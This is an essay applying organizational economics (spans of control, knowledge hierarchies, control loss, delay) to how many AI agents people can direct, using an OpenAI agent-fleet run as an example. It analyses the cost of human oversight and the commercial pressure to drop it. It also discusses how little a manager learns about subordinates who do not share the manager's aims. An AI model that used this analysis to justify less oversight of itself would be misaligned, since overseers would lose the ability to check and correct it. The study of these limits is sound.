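# Span of Control and Knowledge Hierarchies as Limits on a Human-Directed AI Economy

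## The question and the arithmetic of layers

In a human-directed AI economy, AI systems do much of the work, but people set, approve or correct what those systems do. People have limited hours to give instructions, answer questions and check results, however capable the systems become. How much AI work can a given number of people direct?

Organizational economics, the branch of economics that studies how firms arrange their work, has an older version of the same problem. Since at least the 1960s economists have modelled how a manager's limited time holds down the size of a team, and through that the size and shape of a firm. In most of their models people supervise people. Much of the reasoning carries over when some of the subordinates are AI tools, meaning AI systems that carry out assigned work. (The usual name for a tool that works through many steps without help is an AI agent.)

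### Proposals to keep AI as tools

Some people want policy to bring about such an economy. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence in one system. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, wants governments to block that combination with caps on computing power, strict liability for developers and rules that tighten with risk. This would leave "Tool AI", which can still be very capable. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre writes that human control of such tools means people stay centrally involved and do not delegate key decisions. Any autonomy a system has comes with a guaranteed limit on its scope, stated as a credible probability. A coalition that stretches from Steve Bannon to labor unions has since backed the Future of Life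 Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose 34 principles begin with keeping humans in charge (AFP, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). A follow-up roadmap of May 2026, *A Better Path*, adds market incentives that favor controllable tools over autonomous agents, according to an announcement reposted by Donline (2026), a signatory of the Declaration.

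Aguirre accepts that millions of human experts with good tools would take longer to cure diseases than a data center full of artificial geniuses. How much longer depends on how much work each expert can direct.

The number of tools one person can direct also affects whether the arrangement could last. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), economic incentives strongly favor systems that pursue an objective on their own over systems that need constant micromanagement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also counts the pressure to cut human oversight as a significant driver of autonomy. Both arguments rest on incentives rather than measurements, and the incentive could be weak or overwhelming. Oversight adds very little to the cost of the work if one person can direct a thousand tools, but firms have a very good reason to drop it if one person can direct only two.

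### A fleet of 10,000 agents

Fleets of AI agents are already large. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question open for roughly 90 years about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and found it about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 3,000 working years to read those tokens.

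People did steer the run. They assigned some groups of agents to prove that the equations never break down and others to prove that they can. They also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these, a related question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The people steering the run took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem and moved agents to it from others. Later they had Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, collect the most useful insights from each group so that they could prompt other groups with them. Once the agents had a proof, it took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and run the check. OpenAI does not say how many people steered the run, so the number of agents per person cannot be calculated.

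### Three meanings of human direction

Whether 10,000 agents in such a run count as human-directed depends on the meaning of "direction". The word could refer to at least three things, which take vastly different amounts of human time.

On the strictest reading of "human-directed", a person approves every action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated settings, describes one way to build this. The AI system leaves its work in a staging area, and nothing takes effect until a person commits it, which adds delay.

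On a looser reading, a person handles exceptions, which are problems that a worker or tool cannot solve and passes up. Under management by exception, subordinates do the routine work and the manager deals only with what they pass up. This saves a great deal of time, but its well-known weakness is that nobody above hears of a mistake the subordinate fails to notice.

On the loosest reading, a person sets goals and audits results. Many experimental systems for writing software work roughly this way. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) contrasts these systems, in which people do little beyond stating the problem, with coding tools that run inside a programmer's editor and are designed for the programmer to stay involved. The Navier–Stokes run also fits this reading, although the people in charge stepped in several times.

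Approving every action clearly meets Aguirre's standard. Setting goals and auditing meets it only if the goal already settles all the key decisions and some guarantee limits what the AI system does between the goal and the audit. "Prove or disprove this statement" may meet both conditions, but "increase customer satisfaction", which *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives as a typical goal for an agent, probably cannot.

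A rough time budget shows how much this choice matters. Let the tool span, T, be the number of tools or agents that one front-line person directs. If an agent takes 60 actions an hour and the person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, every agent uses half of the person's time, and T is 2. If the agent instead refers only one action in 50 to the person as an exception, and each exception takes five minutes, every agent uses six minutes an hour, and T is 10. If the person only spends ten minutes instructing each agent at the start of an eight-hour shift and ten minutes auditing it at the end, T is 24. These figures are illustrative and ignore the delays that occur when several agents need help at once. Even so, T varies twelvefold depending on what "directs" means, which is worth keeping in mind whenever somebody promises that "humans will remain in control".

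Faster agents do not always increase output. If the agent in the first case doubles its speed, it takes 120 actions an hour, and approving them fills the person's whole hour. T falls to 1, and the person approves as many actions as before. The same goes for exceptions, unless the faster agent also gets stuck less often. Output rises in proportion to speed only with goals and audits, and then only if the audit does not grow with the amount of work. For Navier–Stokes it did not have to grow, because Lean did the checking. *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, noze's commentary on the run, argues that generation takes little effort in such projects while filtering takes much more, and warns that a human filter does not scale along with generation. Mathematics is unusual in having a mechanical checker, whereas medicine, to take noze's example, still has to wait for clinical trials.

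### Spans and layers

When one boss has too much work, organizations typically add more bosses. The arithmetic behind this is simple and, at first sight, encouraging.

The span of control, S, is the number of people who report to one manager, and a layer is one level of a hierarchy. Spans are limited because every subordinate takes up some of the manager's time. Farach (2026) uses a simple model of this limit in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*. If each subordinate uses a share *c* of the manager's time, the largest possible span is 1/*c*. A manager who gives an eighth of the week to each subordinate can have at most eight.

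Now put one person at the top of a pyramid in which every manager has S subordinates. One layer down there are S people, two layers down there are S × S, and L layers down there are S^L. To find how many layers it takes to reach N people, set S^L equal to N and take logarithms:

L = log N / log S, rounded up to a whole number.

With a span of 8, four layers reach 4,096 people and five reach 32,768, so an instruction to 10,000 people passes through five layers, and an instruction to a million passes through seven. Eleven layers would reach about 8.6 billion people, more than the world's population. Narrowing the span to 4 adds only a few layers, with seven needed to reach 10,000 people and ten to reach a million.

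The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of an organization's size, so one with a span of 8 can become eight times as large by adding a single layer. Each layer adds delays and misunderstandings, but directing AI this way would face a more basic obstacle even without them.

### Tools per person

The obstacle is that the extra managers are people too. Take a pyramid of H people and count its managers. Everyone except the person at the top has exactly one boss, and every boss has S subordinates, so there are (H − 1)/S managers. For any large H that is very nearly H/S. Everybody else is on the front line, which makes the front-line share 1 − 1/S, or (S − 1)/S. With a span of 8 this is seven people in eight, almost regardless of how tall the pyramid is. (A pyramid of 585 people with three layers below the top has 73 managers and 512 front-line workers, or 87.5%.)

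If each front-line person directs T tools, the whole fleet is

fleet = T × H × (S − 1)/S.

With S = 8 and T = 10, the ratio is 8.75 tools per person, regardless of how many people there are. A thousand people can direct about 8,750 tools, and a million can direct about 8.75 million.

Adding a layer of human managers multiplies the number of tools under the person at the top by eight, but it also multiplies the number of people by eight, so the number of tools each front-line worker can direct stays the same. The managers coordinate the front line, so that thousands of people with their tools can work on one project instead of thousands of separate ones. That may be very valuable, but managing keeps an eighth of the workforce off the front line.

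The table gives tools per person for the three tool spans in the time budget above.

| Span of control (S) | T = 2 (approve every action) | T = 10 (handle exceptions) | T = 24 (set goals and audit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 18 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 8.75 | 21 |
| 16 | 1.88 | 9.38 | 22.5 |
| No managers at all | 2 | 10 | 24 |

Doubling the span from 8 to 16 frees about half of the managers for front-line work but enlarges the fleet by only 7%. Doubling T would double the fleet, whereas improving the human hierarchy while T stays the same can enlarge it by at most 14%, the gain from abolishing managers altogether.

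T and S are probably not independent. Somebody with twenty agents produces more work for a manager to review than somebody with ten, so a larger T could well mean a smaller S. This matters little to the result, because even if raising T from 10 to 20 cut the span from 8 to 4, the fleet would still grow from 8.75 to 15 tools per person. A deeper uncertainty is whether T follows the same rule as S. Farach notes that a worker who supervises several AI agents may face monitoring and integration costs for each one, but leaves open whether those costs behave like the costs of managing people.

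For a fleet the size of the Navier–Stokes one, the formula gives about 5,700 people if they approve every action, about 1,140 if they handle exceptions and about 480 if they set goals and audit. Employing 5,700 people to approve actions would be impractical for a four-day mathematics project.

The cost of all this human attention is substantial compared with the cost of the AI. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) priced the roughly 300 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents produced across all the problems they tried at $15 million, using public rates for GPT-6 Astra because the internal model's costs are unknown. At those rates, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour if all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours. A person who costs $70 an hour and directs ten agents adds another $7 to each agent-hour, which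 doubles the bill. With only two agents per person, the total would be six times the cost of the AI alone. As AI gets cheaper, human direction makes up a larger share of the total, and leaving it out becomes more tempting.

That leaves two ways to get many more tools per person: a larger T, or layers of AI between people and tools. Codex did a little of the latter when it summarized the agents' findings for use in other groups. The span of control barely affects the number of tools per person, but the reasons a manager has eight subordinates and not eighty still matter, because a person who answers questions from agents is in much the same position as a manager who answers them from staff.

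## How knowledge hierarchies limit a manager's span

A manager can supervise only a limited number of subordinates, partly because subordinates get stuck and ask for help. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) provides the standard economic model of this limit. Managers in the model solve problems that workers cannot, and the time this takes limits how many workers each manager can help. They do not give orders or check work.

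### Problems, learning and asking

Front-line workers, or producers, spend all their time producing, and each runs into one problem per period, say an eight-hour day. A producer who solves the day's problem makes one unit of output, and one who cannot makes nothing unless somebody else supplies the answer.

Problems can be arranged along a line from the most common to the rarest. Learning to solve them costs c per unit of length anywhere on this line, and each person who learns a given stretch bears that cost separately. The cost is the same whether that person uses the knowledge once a year or once an hour.

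Each request for help uses a share of the helper's working time, called the helping time, h. If h = 0.1, one request takes 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. The helper spends that time even without knowing the answer, because they have to talk with the person asking to find out what the problem is.

The model also assumes that people cannot easily tell who would know the answer to a problem they can't solve. Much expertise is tacit, so people can use it but cannot write it down well enough for others to look it up. A person who cannot solve a problem often cannot classify it either. Somebody with chest pain, for example, may not know whether they need a cardiologist or an antacid. If every problem came with a reliable label, a directory of specialists would be enough and layers would be unnecessary.

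### Why the best arrangement is a pyramid

Producers should learn to solve the most common problems. Each problem costs the same to learn, so a producer who knew how to solve a rare problem but not a common one could solve more problems for the same money by learning the common one instead.

Teaching a hundred producers to solve a rare problem is wasteful if each would use the solution once a year, but a specialist who only answered their questions would use it about twice a week. The organization therefore does better to train a few people to solve the rarer problems and take them off production, so that they spend all their time using what they have learned.

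These specialists only see problems that the producers could not solve, so they don't need to know how to solve the common ones. In the best arrangement, therefore, producers and specialists know different things, with no overlap. Real managers often know their subordinates' work, usually because they used to do it, but in the model learning it would be wasted effort.

A stuck producer cannot tell who has the answer, so it makes sense to first ask the specialists who can solve the most common remaining problems. They solve some and pass the rest to people who can solve rarer ones. Each layer receives fewer problems than the one below and needs fewer people, so the hierarchy is shaped like a pyramid.

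Let z be the share of problems that producers can solve. Each producer sends up 1 − z problems a day and so uses h(1 − z) of a manager's time, which gives the manager a span of

S = 1 / (h(1 − z)).

Farach's *c*, the share of a manager's time that one subordinate uses, is h(1 − z) in this notation. With h = 0.1, a manager can serve 20 producers who solve half their problems, or 100 who solve 90% of them. The same arithmetic gave a tool span of 10 for management by exception, but in Garicano's model the organization also chooses z.

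### The formula for the span

A formula requires an assumption about how quickly problems become rare. With an exponential distribution, producers who have learned the first x units of the line cannot solve a share e^(−λx) of their problems, where λ measures how predictable the work is. When λ is high, learning a short stretch of the line is enough to solve nearly all problems.

The important quantity is the ratio λ/c, which measures how much a given amount of spending on learning reduces the share of problems that a producer cannot solve. Halving that share costs 0.69 × c/λ. If λ/c is 20, that is about 3.5% of what the producer could make in a day.

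For an organization large enough to keep adding layers, the best span is

S = λ/c − ln h,

and it is the same at every layer. This comes from balancing the cost of learning against the cost of asking. Let D be the cost of getting an unsolved problem solved by people higher up. A little more learning costs each producer c per unit and saves λ(1 − z) requests per unit, so the organization should keep teaching producers until c = λ(1 − z)D. Managers' learning costs c per unit as well, but each request uses only a fraction h of a manager. If managers solve a share s of what reaches them, their learning should stop where hc = λ(1 − s)D. Dividing the manager's condition by the producer's gives 1 − s = h(1 − z), which equals 1/S. Managers therefore pass on one problem in S, and each manager in the next layer can serve S managers below.

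The size of S follows from the accounts. Everybody starts out identical in this version of the model, so everybody must end up with the same net output, w, after paying for their learning. A producer's one unit of output has to cover w, the producer's own learning and the cost of the problems sent up:

1 = w + (c/λ)(1 + ln(hS)).

A problem sent up costs h of a manager, plus another D in the one case out of S that goes higher. This works out to

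w = (c/λ)(S − 1 − ln S).

When we substitute the expression for w into the producer's accounts, the logarithms of S cancel, leaving 1 = (c/λ)(S + ln h), which is the formula above.

The same solution gives 1 − 1/(hS) as the share of problems solved on the front line and 1/(h(S − 1)) as the average number of layers a problem goes through above the front line. Both formulas require hS to be greater than 1, since otherwise the share would be zero or negative.

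| Value of learning (λ/c) | Helping time (h) | Span (S) | Solved on the front line | Average layers consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 21.6 | 77% | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 22.3 | 55% | 0.47 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 42.3 | 76% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 12.3 | 19% | 0.88 |

These values are illustrative, and the spans are wider than the span of 8 in the earlier examples. With h = 0.2, a span of 8 would need a λ/c of only about 6.4.

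### Cheaper communication and cheaper knowledge

Halving helping time from 0.2 to 0.1 widens the span by only 3%, even though managers handle each request twice as fast. If producers had kept the same knowledge, the span would have doubled from 21.6 to 43.2. But when helping takes less time, it is no longer worth teaching producers as much, so the share of problems they solve falls from 77% to 55%. Managers then get almost twice as many requests from each producer, which offsets most of the time saved.

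Nearly all of the benefit of faster help therefore comes as lower training costs, and spans widen very little. This holds only if the organization cuts what its producers know. If it left their knowledge unchanged, it would keep the doubled span. Whether firms with AI agents on the front line would make that cut depends on how much they save by using less capable agents.

Halving c, the cost of knowledge, takes λ/c from 20 to 40 and, at h = 0.1, widens the span from 22.3 to 42.3. Although c falls for managers too in the model, their spans widen because the people below them learn more and ask for help less often, which leaves managers time for more producers. Within this range, making knowledge cheaper widens spans far more than making communication cheaper does. It also makes producers more independent, whereas cheaper communication makes them more dependent on experts.

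Less predictable work (a lower λ) narrows spans just as more expensive knowledge does, because λ enters the formula only through λ/c. Halving λ from the base case of λ/c = 20 and h = 0.1 cuts the span to 12.3, and producers then solve only 19% of the problems they encounter. A firm whose work changes constantly should therefore have narrow spans and busy experts, even if its staff are as able as other firms'.

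Shortening helping time has little effect on spans until it is so short that producers should learn nothing and pass up every problem. With λ/c = 20, this happens below about 0.043, or 21 minutes a day, the point at which hS falls to 1. The span of the managers directly above the producers is then 1/h, so halving helping time from 0.02 to 0.01 doubles that span from 50 to 100. Managers higher up still have spans of about 24.

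All these results also depend on problems being hard to label. *Improving the Organization of Knowledge in Production by Screening Problems* (Carmona and Laohakunakorn, 2024) lets workers try to identify a problem before anyone tries to solve it. If identifying a problem costs as much as solving it, Garicano's hierarchy is still the best arrangement. If identifying it costs little, workers should screen every problem that neither they nor the top managers can solve and send those they identify straight to the people who can solve them. Anything they neither solve nor identify goes to the top managers. Experts in the middle then lose no time to problems they cannot solve, whereas in Garicano's model each request takes h of their time whether or not they can solve it.

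### People of unequal knowledge

If everyone starts out equally able, pay only makes up for the cost of learning. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, let people differ in skill and compete for places in hierarchies. In their model, more able experts end up with larger teams, and so wider spans.

To see why, let q be the share of all problems that an expert can solve, including those that producers solve themselves. The team's output is then S × q. With h = 0.1, an expert can serve 20 producers who solve half their problems or 40 who solve three quarters. An expert with q = 0.90 gets 18 units from the weaker team and 36 from the stronger one, while an expert with q = 0.98 gets 19.6 and 39.2. Replacing the weaker expert with the better one therefore adds 1.6 units to the weaker team's output but 3.2 to the stronger team's. As a result,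 the better expert can outbid the other for the stronger producers, and gets a team twice as large.

The single S used to calculate tools per person for a whole economy is therefore an average that may hide large differences. Average earnings may hide them too, because hierarchies widen the gaps in knowledge and pay compared with an economy in which everyone works alone, and less skilled workers learn and earn relatively less.

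Easier communication widens the pay gap at the top further, because the best experts can spread their knowledge over more workers. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a survey of this literature, calls these experts superstars. Workers just below them suffer, since their knowledge was valuable mainly because it saved the superstars' time, and that time is now less scarce. Pay becomes more equal at the bottom. Easier learning has the opposite effects on wage inequality.

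The survey connects this with American wages since the late 1980s, when inequality rose markedly in the top half of the distribution and fell slightly in the bottom half. This explanation fits the data decently, but so does a rival one in which computers replaced routine work in the middle of the distribution. The survey treats the two as compatible. Wage data of this kind cannot show how many people a manager can direct, so evidence from inside firms is more useful.

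### Law offices

Lawyers are a good test case because they sell little besides knowledge and time. Garicano and Hubbard (2007), in *Managerial Leverage Is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, studied thousands of American law offices using confidential data from the 1992 Census of Services. Partners serve as the experts, and associates handle the less demanding work. The theory is that lawyers in larger markets can specialize in one field and learn it more deeply, but deep knowledge is worth acquiring only if someone else handles the easy cases. Partners in larger markets should therefore have more associates.

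In Garicano and Hubbard's 2005 draft of the article, the proportion of lawyers working in a hierarchy, meaning an office with at least one associate, tends to be 4.3 percentage points higher with each doubling of a county's employment. The share who are associates rises by 3.5 points, while the share who are partners in such offices does not change detectably. Roughly the same share of lawyers therefore directs more associates.

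Lawyers in big cities may have different clients, so the draft controls for population and the mix of local industries, and then restricts the sample to small, isolated counties, where the results are very similar. The results also hold among offices with the same number of lawyers, so they do not just reflect the larger size of big-city firms.

The pattern also varies as the theory predicts. It is stronger in offices that serve businesses, at 5.6 points per doubling, and absent in those that serve individuals, perhaps because individuals' cases are routine enough for any lawyer to know the answers. Regulation restricts what work lawyers can hand to paralegals and secretaries, and the non-lawyer share of staff varies little with market size. Among offices that serve businesses, it is only about four points higher in very large markets than in very small ones.

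Small offices provide some evidence against rival theories. If partners existed mainly to monitor a team or coordinate its members, there would have to be a team. Yet 11% of offices have exactly one associate, and among offices with any associates, one is the most common number. (Monitoring could of course still matter in the rest.)

The law office data do not support a wide span, since only 8% of offices have more associates than partners. Experts in Garicano's model only help their subordinates, which makes no sense for an expert with fewer than one subordinate, so partners must be spending much of their time on their own cases. The study also does not measure h, c or λ, so it tests the direction of an effect but not the formula.

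The gains from organizing work this way may still be large. In *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard (2016) use a model of how lawyers organize and what they earn to estimate that hierarchies raise productivity in American legal services by at least 30%. In the base case with λ/c = 20 and h = 0.1, the corresponding gain over everyone working alone is about 14%. According to Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's survey, other work on law firms confirms that more knowledgeable lawyers lead larger teams and work with more knowledgeable associates.

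### French manufacturers

*The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) uses much broader data, covering most French manufacturing firms from 2002 to 2007 and about 90% of the sector's value added. It sorts employees by occupation into up to four layers: owners and directors at the top, then senior staff, then supervisors, and finally clerks and blue-collar workers together. It uses wages to measure knowledge.

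In a later version of Garicano's model, each firm has exactly one person at the top, so a growing firm must decide when to add a layer. While the number of layers stays fixed, the firm can produce more only if everyone knows more, so that managers get fewer questions and can have larger teams. Wages should therefore rise at every level. Once the firm adds a new top manager to handle the rarest problems, everyone below needs less knowledge, and average wages in the existing layers should fall. This prediction is unusual, because in most theories growing firms pay more at every level.

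French data support this. Average wages in existing layers fall by 12.2% relative to trend when a firm adds a layer and rise by 12.2% when it drops one. In firms that grow without adding a layer, wages rise at every level. About one firm in eight adds a layer in a given year, but these firms account for 40% of the total change in value added.

The firms typically hire less experienced people at lower wages and promote or lose their highest-paid employees, while the pay of those who stay hardly changes. One firm that went from two layers to three increased its value added by about 12%. It gained about seven production workers, four managers above them and a new manager on top. Average wages fell by roughly 6% in the bottom layer and 17% in the middle one.

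If a firm did nothing more than give its best-paid worker the title of supervisor, average pay among the remaining workers would fall. Caliendo and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of wages within firms before and after the change. They find that the distribution shifts, which a new title alone would not cause.

The evidence supports the model's account of who knows what better than its account of how many people a manager can have. The model predicts that when a firm adds a layer and its workers know less, they should ask more questions, so each existing manager should have fewer subordinates. Mostly, managers' spans increase instead. In firms that go from two layers to three, hours of front-line work per hour of second-layer work rise by about 19% on average. Caliendo and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including further growth during the same year, difficulty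 in hiring knowledgeable people quickly, and a change in communication costs as the firm adds a layer.

Many real firms also don't fit the pyramid. Among French firms with all four layers, only 56.5% have hours that stay level or fall at each step up. Wages and layers do move together as the theory predicts, but the study can't show that one causes the other, because the firms chose to reorganize and there was no outside shock to separate causes from effects.

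### Obedience, honesty and other omissions

Garicano's model assumes that everyone shares the organization's goals. Producers work as hard as they can, ask for help exactly when they need it and follow the advice they get. Real employees may ask too often to save themselves effort or too rarely to avoid looking ignorant, and some will ignore the answer. In a separate line of research dating back to the 1970s, managers monitor subordinates instead of answering their questions, so the span depends on how long it takes to monitor each one.

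Most managers both answer questions and watch their producers work. In the base case, answering each producer's questions takes about 4.5% of a manager's time. If watching that producer takes another 5%, the span drops from 22.3 to about 10.5, and it could not exceed 20 even if answering questions took no time.

A wide span is also less desirable if producers may disobey, because spans in the model widen when producers know a lot and rarely ask for help. With h = 0.1, producers who solve 99% of their problems allow a span of 1,000, but their manager hears about only one problem in a hundred. This saves the manager time without any drawback if the producers share the manager's aims, but if they do not, the manager knows very little about what a thousand subordinates are doing.

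The model also excludes honest mistakes, because it assumes that producers always know whether they have solved a problem. It therefore leaves out the main weakness of management by exception, which is that workers don't report errors they haven't noticed.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *Optimal Contracting and the Organization of Knowledge*, Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo (2015) add contracts to the model and study hierarchies in markets where both sides have private information. This allows for people being dishonest about what they know, which is still different from a subordinate pursuing a goal other than the manager's.

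The model's managers only answer questions. Each producer's problem is separate, so nobody has to settle priorities or make sure that different pieces of work fit together. Producers learn nothing from the answers, so the same problem can come back the next day and take just as much time to answer. Requests never wait in line, and problems and answers can pass through any number of layers without being misunderstood.

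## What is lost and delayed as direction passes through layers

Real instructions get distorted and delayed as they pass through layers, unlike the questions and answers in Garicano's model. Economists have asked since the 1960s whether this stops firms from growing. In a human-directed AI economy, the same problem could also limit how many tools can work on one leader's plan.

### Williamson's model of control loss

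In the early twentieth century the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and arguments along a chain by word of mouth. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites. In another version, each person copied the previous person's drawing of an owl, and after eighteen copies the drawing was recognizably a cat. People in these chains were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

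Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) applied Bartlett's findings to firms. Instructions travel down and reports travel up through the same chain of managers, so each new layer adds a retelling in both directions. The leader's time is also limited, so learning about new parts of a firm means knowing less about the old ones. Williamson called the combined effect control loss. It would occur even if every subordinate shared the leader's goals, and it is worse when they don't.

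Let r be the share of a manager's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If r is the same at every layer, a share r^L of the leader's intentions remains after L layers. With r = 0.9, that is 81% after two layers, 59% after five and 35% after ten.

This assumes that nobody lower down corrects errors made higher up. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) defends the assumption on the grounds that a boss who misunderstood an instruction is unlikely to pass on the right one. That seems a little too strict, because workers who know what a job is for can sometimes tell that an instruction makes no sense and ask about it.

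A firm with L layers below the top has S^L front-line workers. Each would produce one unit of output if perfectly directed but actually produces r^L units, which sell for P each after the cost of materials. Front-line workers earn w₀, and pay rises by a factor of β with each step up the hierarchy. Adding a layer multiplies the workforce by S but output only by rS, so costs eventually catch up with revenue. In this notation, the formula that Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, gives for the most profitable number of layers is

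L* = [ln(w₀/P) + ln(S/(S − β)) + ln(ln S / ln(rS))] / ln r.

The first term compares a front-line worker's wage with the value of what that worker would produce under perfect direction. The second accounts for the managers' pay, and the third is a small correction for the output lost by adding another layer. Taking the logarithms away makes the formula easier to interpret:

r^L* = (w₀/P) × S/(S − β) × ln S / ln(rS).

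The firm should keep adding layers until the share of the leader's intention that survives roughly equals labor costs divided by the value of perfectly directed work.

Suppose the span is 8, pay rises by half with each step up, and a front-line worker earns half of what perfectly directed work would bring in. With r = 0.8, the best firm has two layers and 64 front-line workers. With r = 0.9, it has four layers and about 4,100 front-line workers, and a fifth layer would make it lose money. With r = 0.95, it has nine layers and 134 million front-line workers. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that predicting a firm's size with this model requires a very precise estimate of r.

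Williamson also considered the case in which r falls as spans widen, because a manager with more subordinates has less time for each. Wider spans then reduce the number of times direction is retold but make each retelling less accurate. In this version, larger firms have more layers and narrower spans, although Mookherjee suspects that this result depends on the formula Williamson chose for r.

Control may also get worse over time. A leader with poor information asks worse questions and gets even poorer information in return. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated this for one boss and one subordinate through 100 rounds of decisions. In eight of ten runs, control suddenly collapsed and never recovered. However, no collapse occurred in an earlier version of their model, in which the quality of the answers fell in proportion to the quality of the questions. They considered a proportional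 decline unrealistic, partly because of experiments like Bartlett's, and made the answers deteriorate faster. Their simulation shows that a vicious circle is possible, but it is weak evidence that one is inevitable.

### Whether supervision can prevent control loss

Williamson took r as given. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, derived control loss from one possible cause, employees' preference not to work. In their model, supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates and check on them at random. If a supervisor finds that someone worked only part of the week, the firm pays only for that part. Everyone else gets a full week's wage.

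A firm with one boss and no other supervisors cannot grow very far. Every new worker reduces the chance that the boss will check on any particular one, so everybody works less.

Adding layers of supervisors lets a firm grow beyond the number of workers one boss can watch. If a boss does best with eight workers, the boss can hire eight supervisors instead and watch them in the same way. With the same pay and the same chance of being checked, the supervisors will work as hard as the workers did. Each supervisor can then watch eight people, and the same arrangement can repeat at each layer below. As long as a boss with one team earns more than the boss would by doing production work alone, every additional layer raises profits and the firm can grow without limit.

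This only works if people do not know when the checks will come. If they do know, and work only while somebody is watching, getting ten people to work 80% of the week takes eight working weeks of supervision every week. If the supervisors behave the same way, they need eight weeks of supervision too, and so on up to the owner, who would have to supply eight weeks of supervision but has only one.

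Calvo and Wellisz's proof is disputed. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in 1981, while Mookherjee treats it as sound and cites later models in which its result holds under more realistic assumptions. The proof assumes that supervisors report honestly. In a 1986 model by the economist Jean Tirole, a subordinate can bribe a supervisor to hide evidence, so the employer has to pay supervisors extra for revealing it. According to Mookherjee, such collusion limits firm size in one later model but not in another.

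Even if the proof is correct, it does not account for the distortion in Bartlett's experiments. Random checks can make people work hard, but a worker who has misunderstood an instruction will work hard at the wrong thing. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, supervisors affect output only by keeping others working, so their failings do not multiply from layer to layer as they do in Williamson's model.

Qian's *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (1994) combined the two approaches. In its model, output depends on the effort of everyone in the chain of command multiplied together, and in the best hierarchy both effort and pay are highest at the top. Readers disagree on whether this brings back a limit on size. Mookherjee's survey finds a limit if everyone must fall at least slightly short of full effort, because each layer then loses something and the losses multiply. Goubko and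 Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* (2008), read Qian as showing that profits keep rising with size.

How much of a leader's intention survives depends on whether losses shrink toward the top. Suppose the bottom layer loses 10% of what it receives, the one above loses 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. At least 81% of the intention then survives, however many layers there are. A firm has good reason to aim for this pattern, because it has few top managers and a mistake by any of them affects everyone below.

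In Goubko and Mishin's model, control loss necessarily limits a firm's growth only if managers nearer the top lose more control than those below them. For such a limit to exist, managers' pay would also have to more than double when the unit they run doubles in size. Goubko and Mishin cite evidence that it rises by only about 15% to 32%. This suggests that control loss need not stop firms from growing, but the conclusion is inferred from pay and depends on the model being right.

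### Delay

Even an undistorted message takes time to pass through a layer. Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) models managers as information processors with limited capacity and studies the trade-off between the number of managers and the time they take to turn information into a decision.

Suppose a firm needs to add up the sales of 10,000 shops, and a person can add one number to a running total each minute. One person would need 10,000 minutes, or about 21 working days. A hundred people could each add up the sales of 100 shops and then combine their totals in pairs over seven one-minute rounds, finishing in 107 minutes. Five thousand people would need 15 minutes. Hiring more people would hardly help, because each round of combining can at best halve the number of totals.

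The shortest possible delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of shops. A million shops would take about 21 minutes with enough people, only six minutes longer than 10,000 shops. But managers usually have to read reports, draw conclusions and explain them to somebody else, rather than just add numbers, so one round may take days.

Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, ask whether such delays limit the size of firms. The firm in their model has to keep forecasting total demand from many markets. Being bigger helps in some ways, because ups and downs in different markets partly cancel out and information about one market may help predict another. But a bigger firm takes longer to combine its information, so some of it is out of date when the firm makes a decision. The firm cannot avoid this by splitting into small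 independent divisions, because somebody still has to combine the divisions' forecasts, or it has in effect become several small firms.

The advantages of size can outweigh the delay. A large firm can combine recent figures from some markets with older figures from others, and under some of Van Zandt and Radner's assumptions larger firms always do better. Van Zandt, in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, finds that hierarchies can grow larger if they leave some decisions to lower levels. Delays and administrative costs still eventually limit their size, and the best size is smaller when conditions change quickly.

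Delays do more harm when AI tools are fast, because the tools do more work on outdated instructions before new ones arrive. If each layer of managers takes one working day to pass on a question or an answer, a question that goes up five layers takes ten working days to be answered, even if no manager is busy when it arrives. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof in less than four days, so the run would have ended long before the first answer arrived. Competitors will have fast tools too, so conditions will also change more quickly. Van Zandt and Radner make the same point about information technology in general, which speeds up both a firm's decisions and its competitors' moves.

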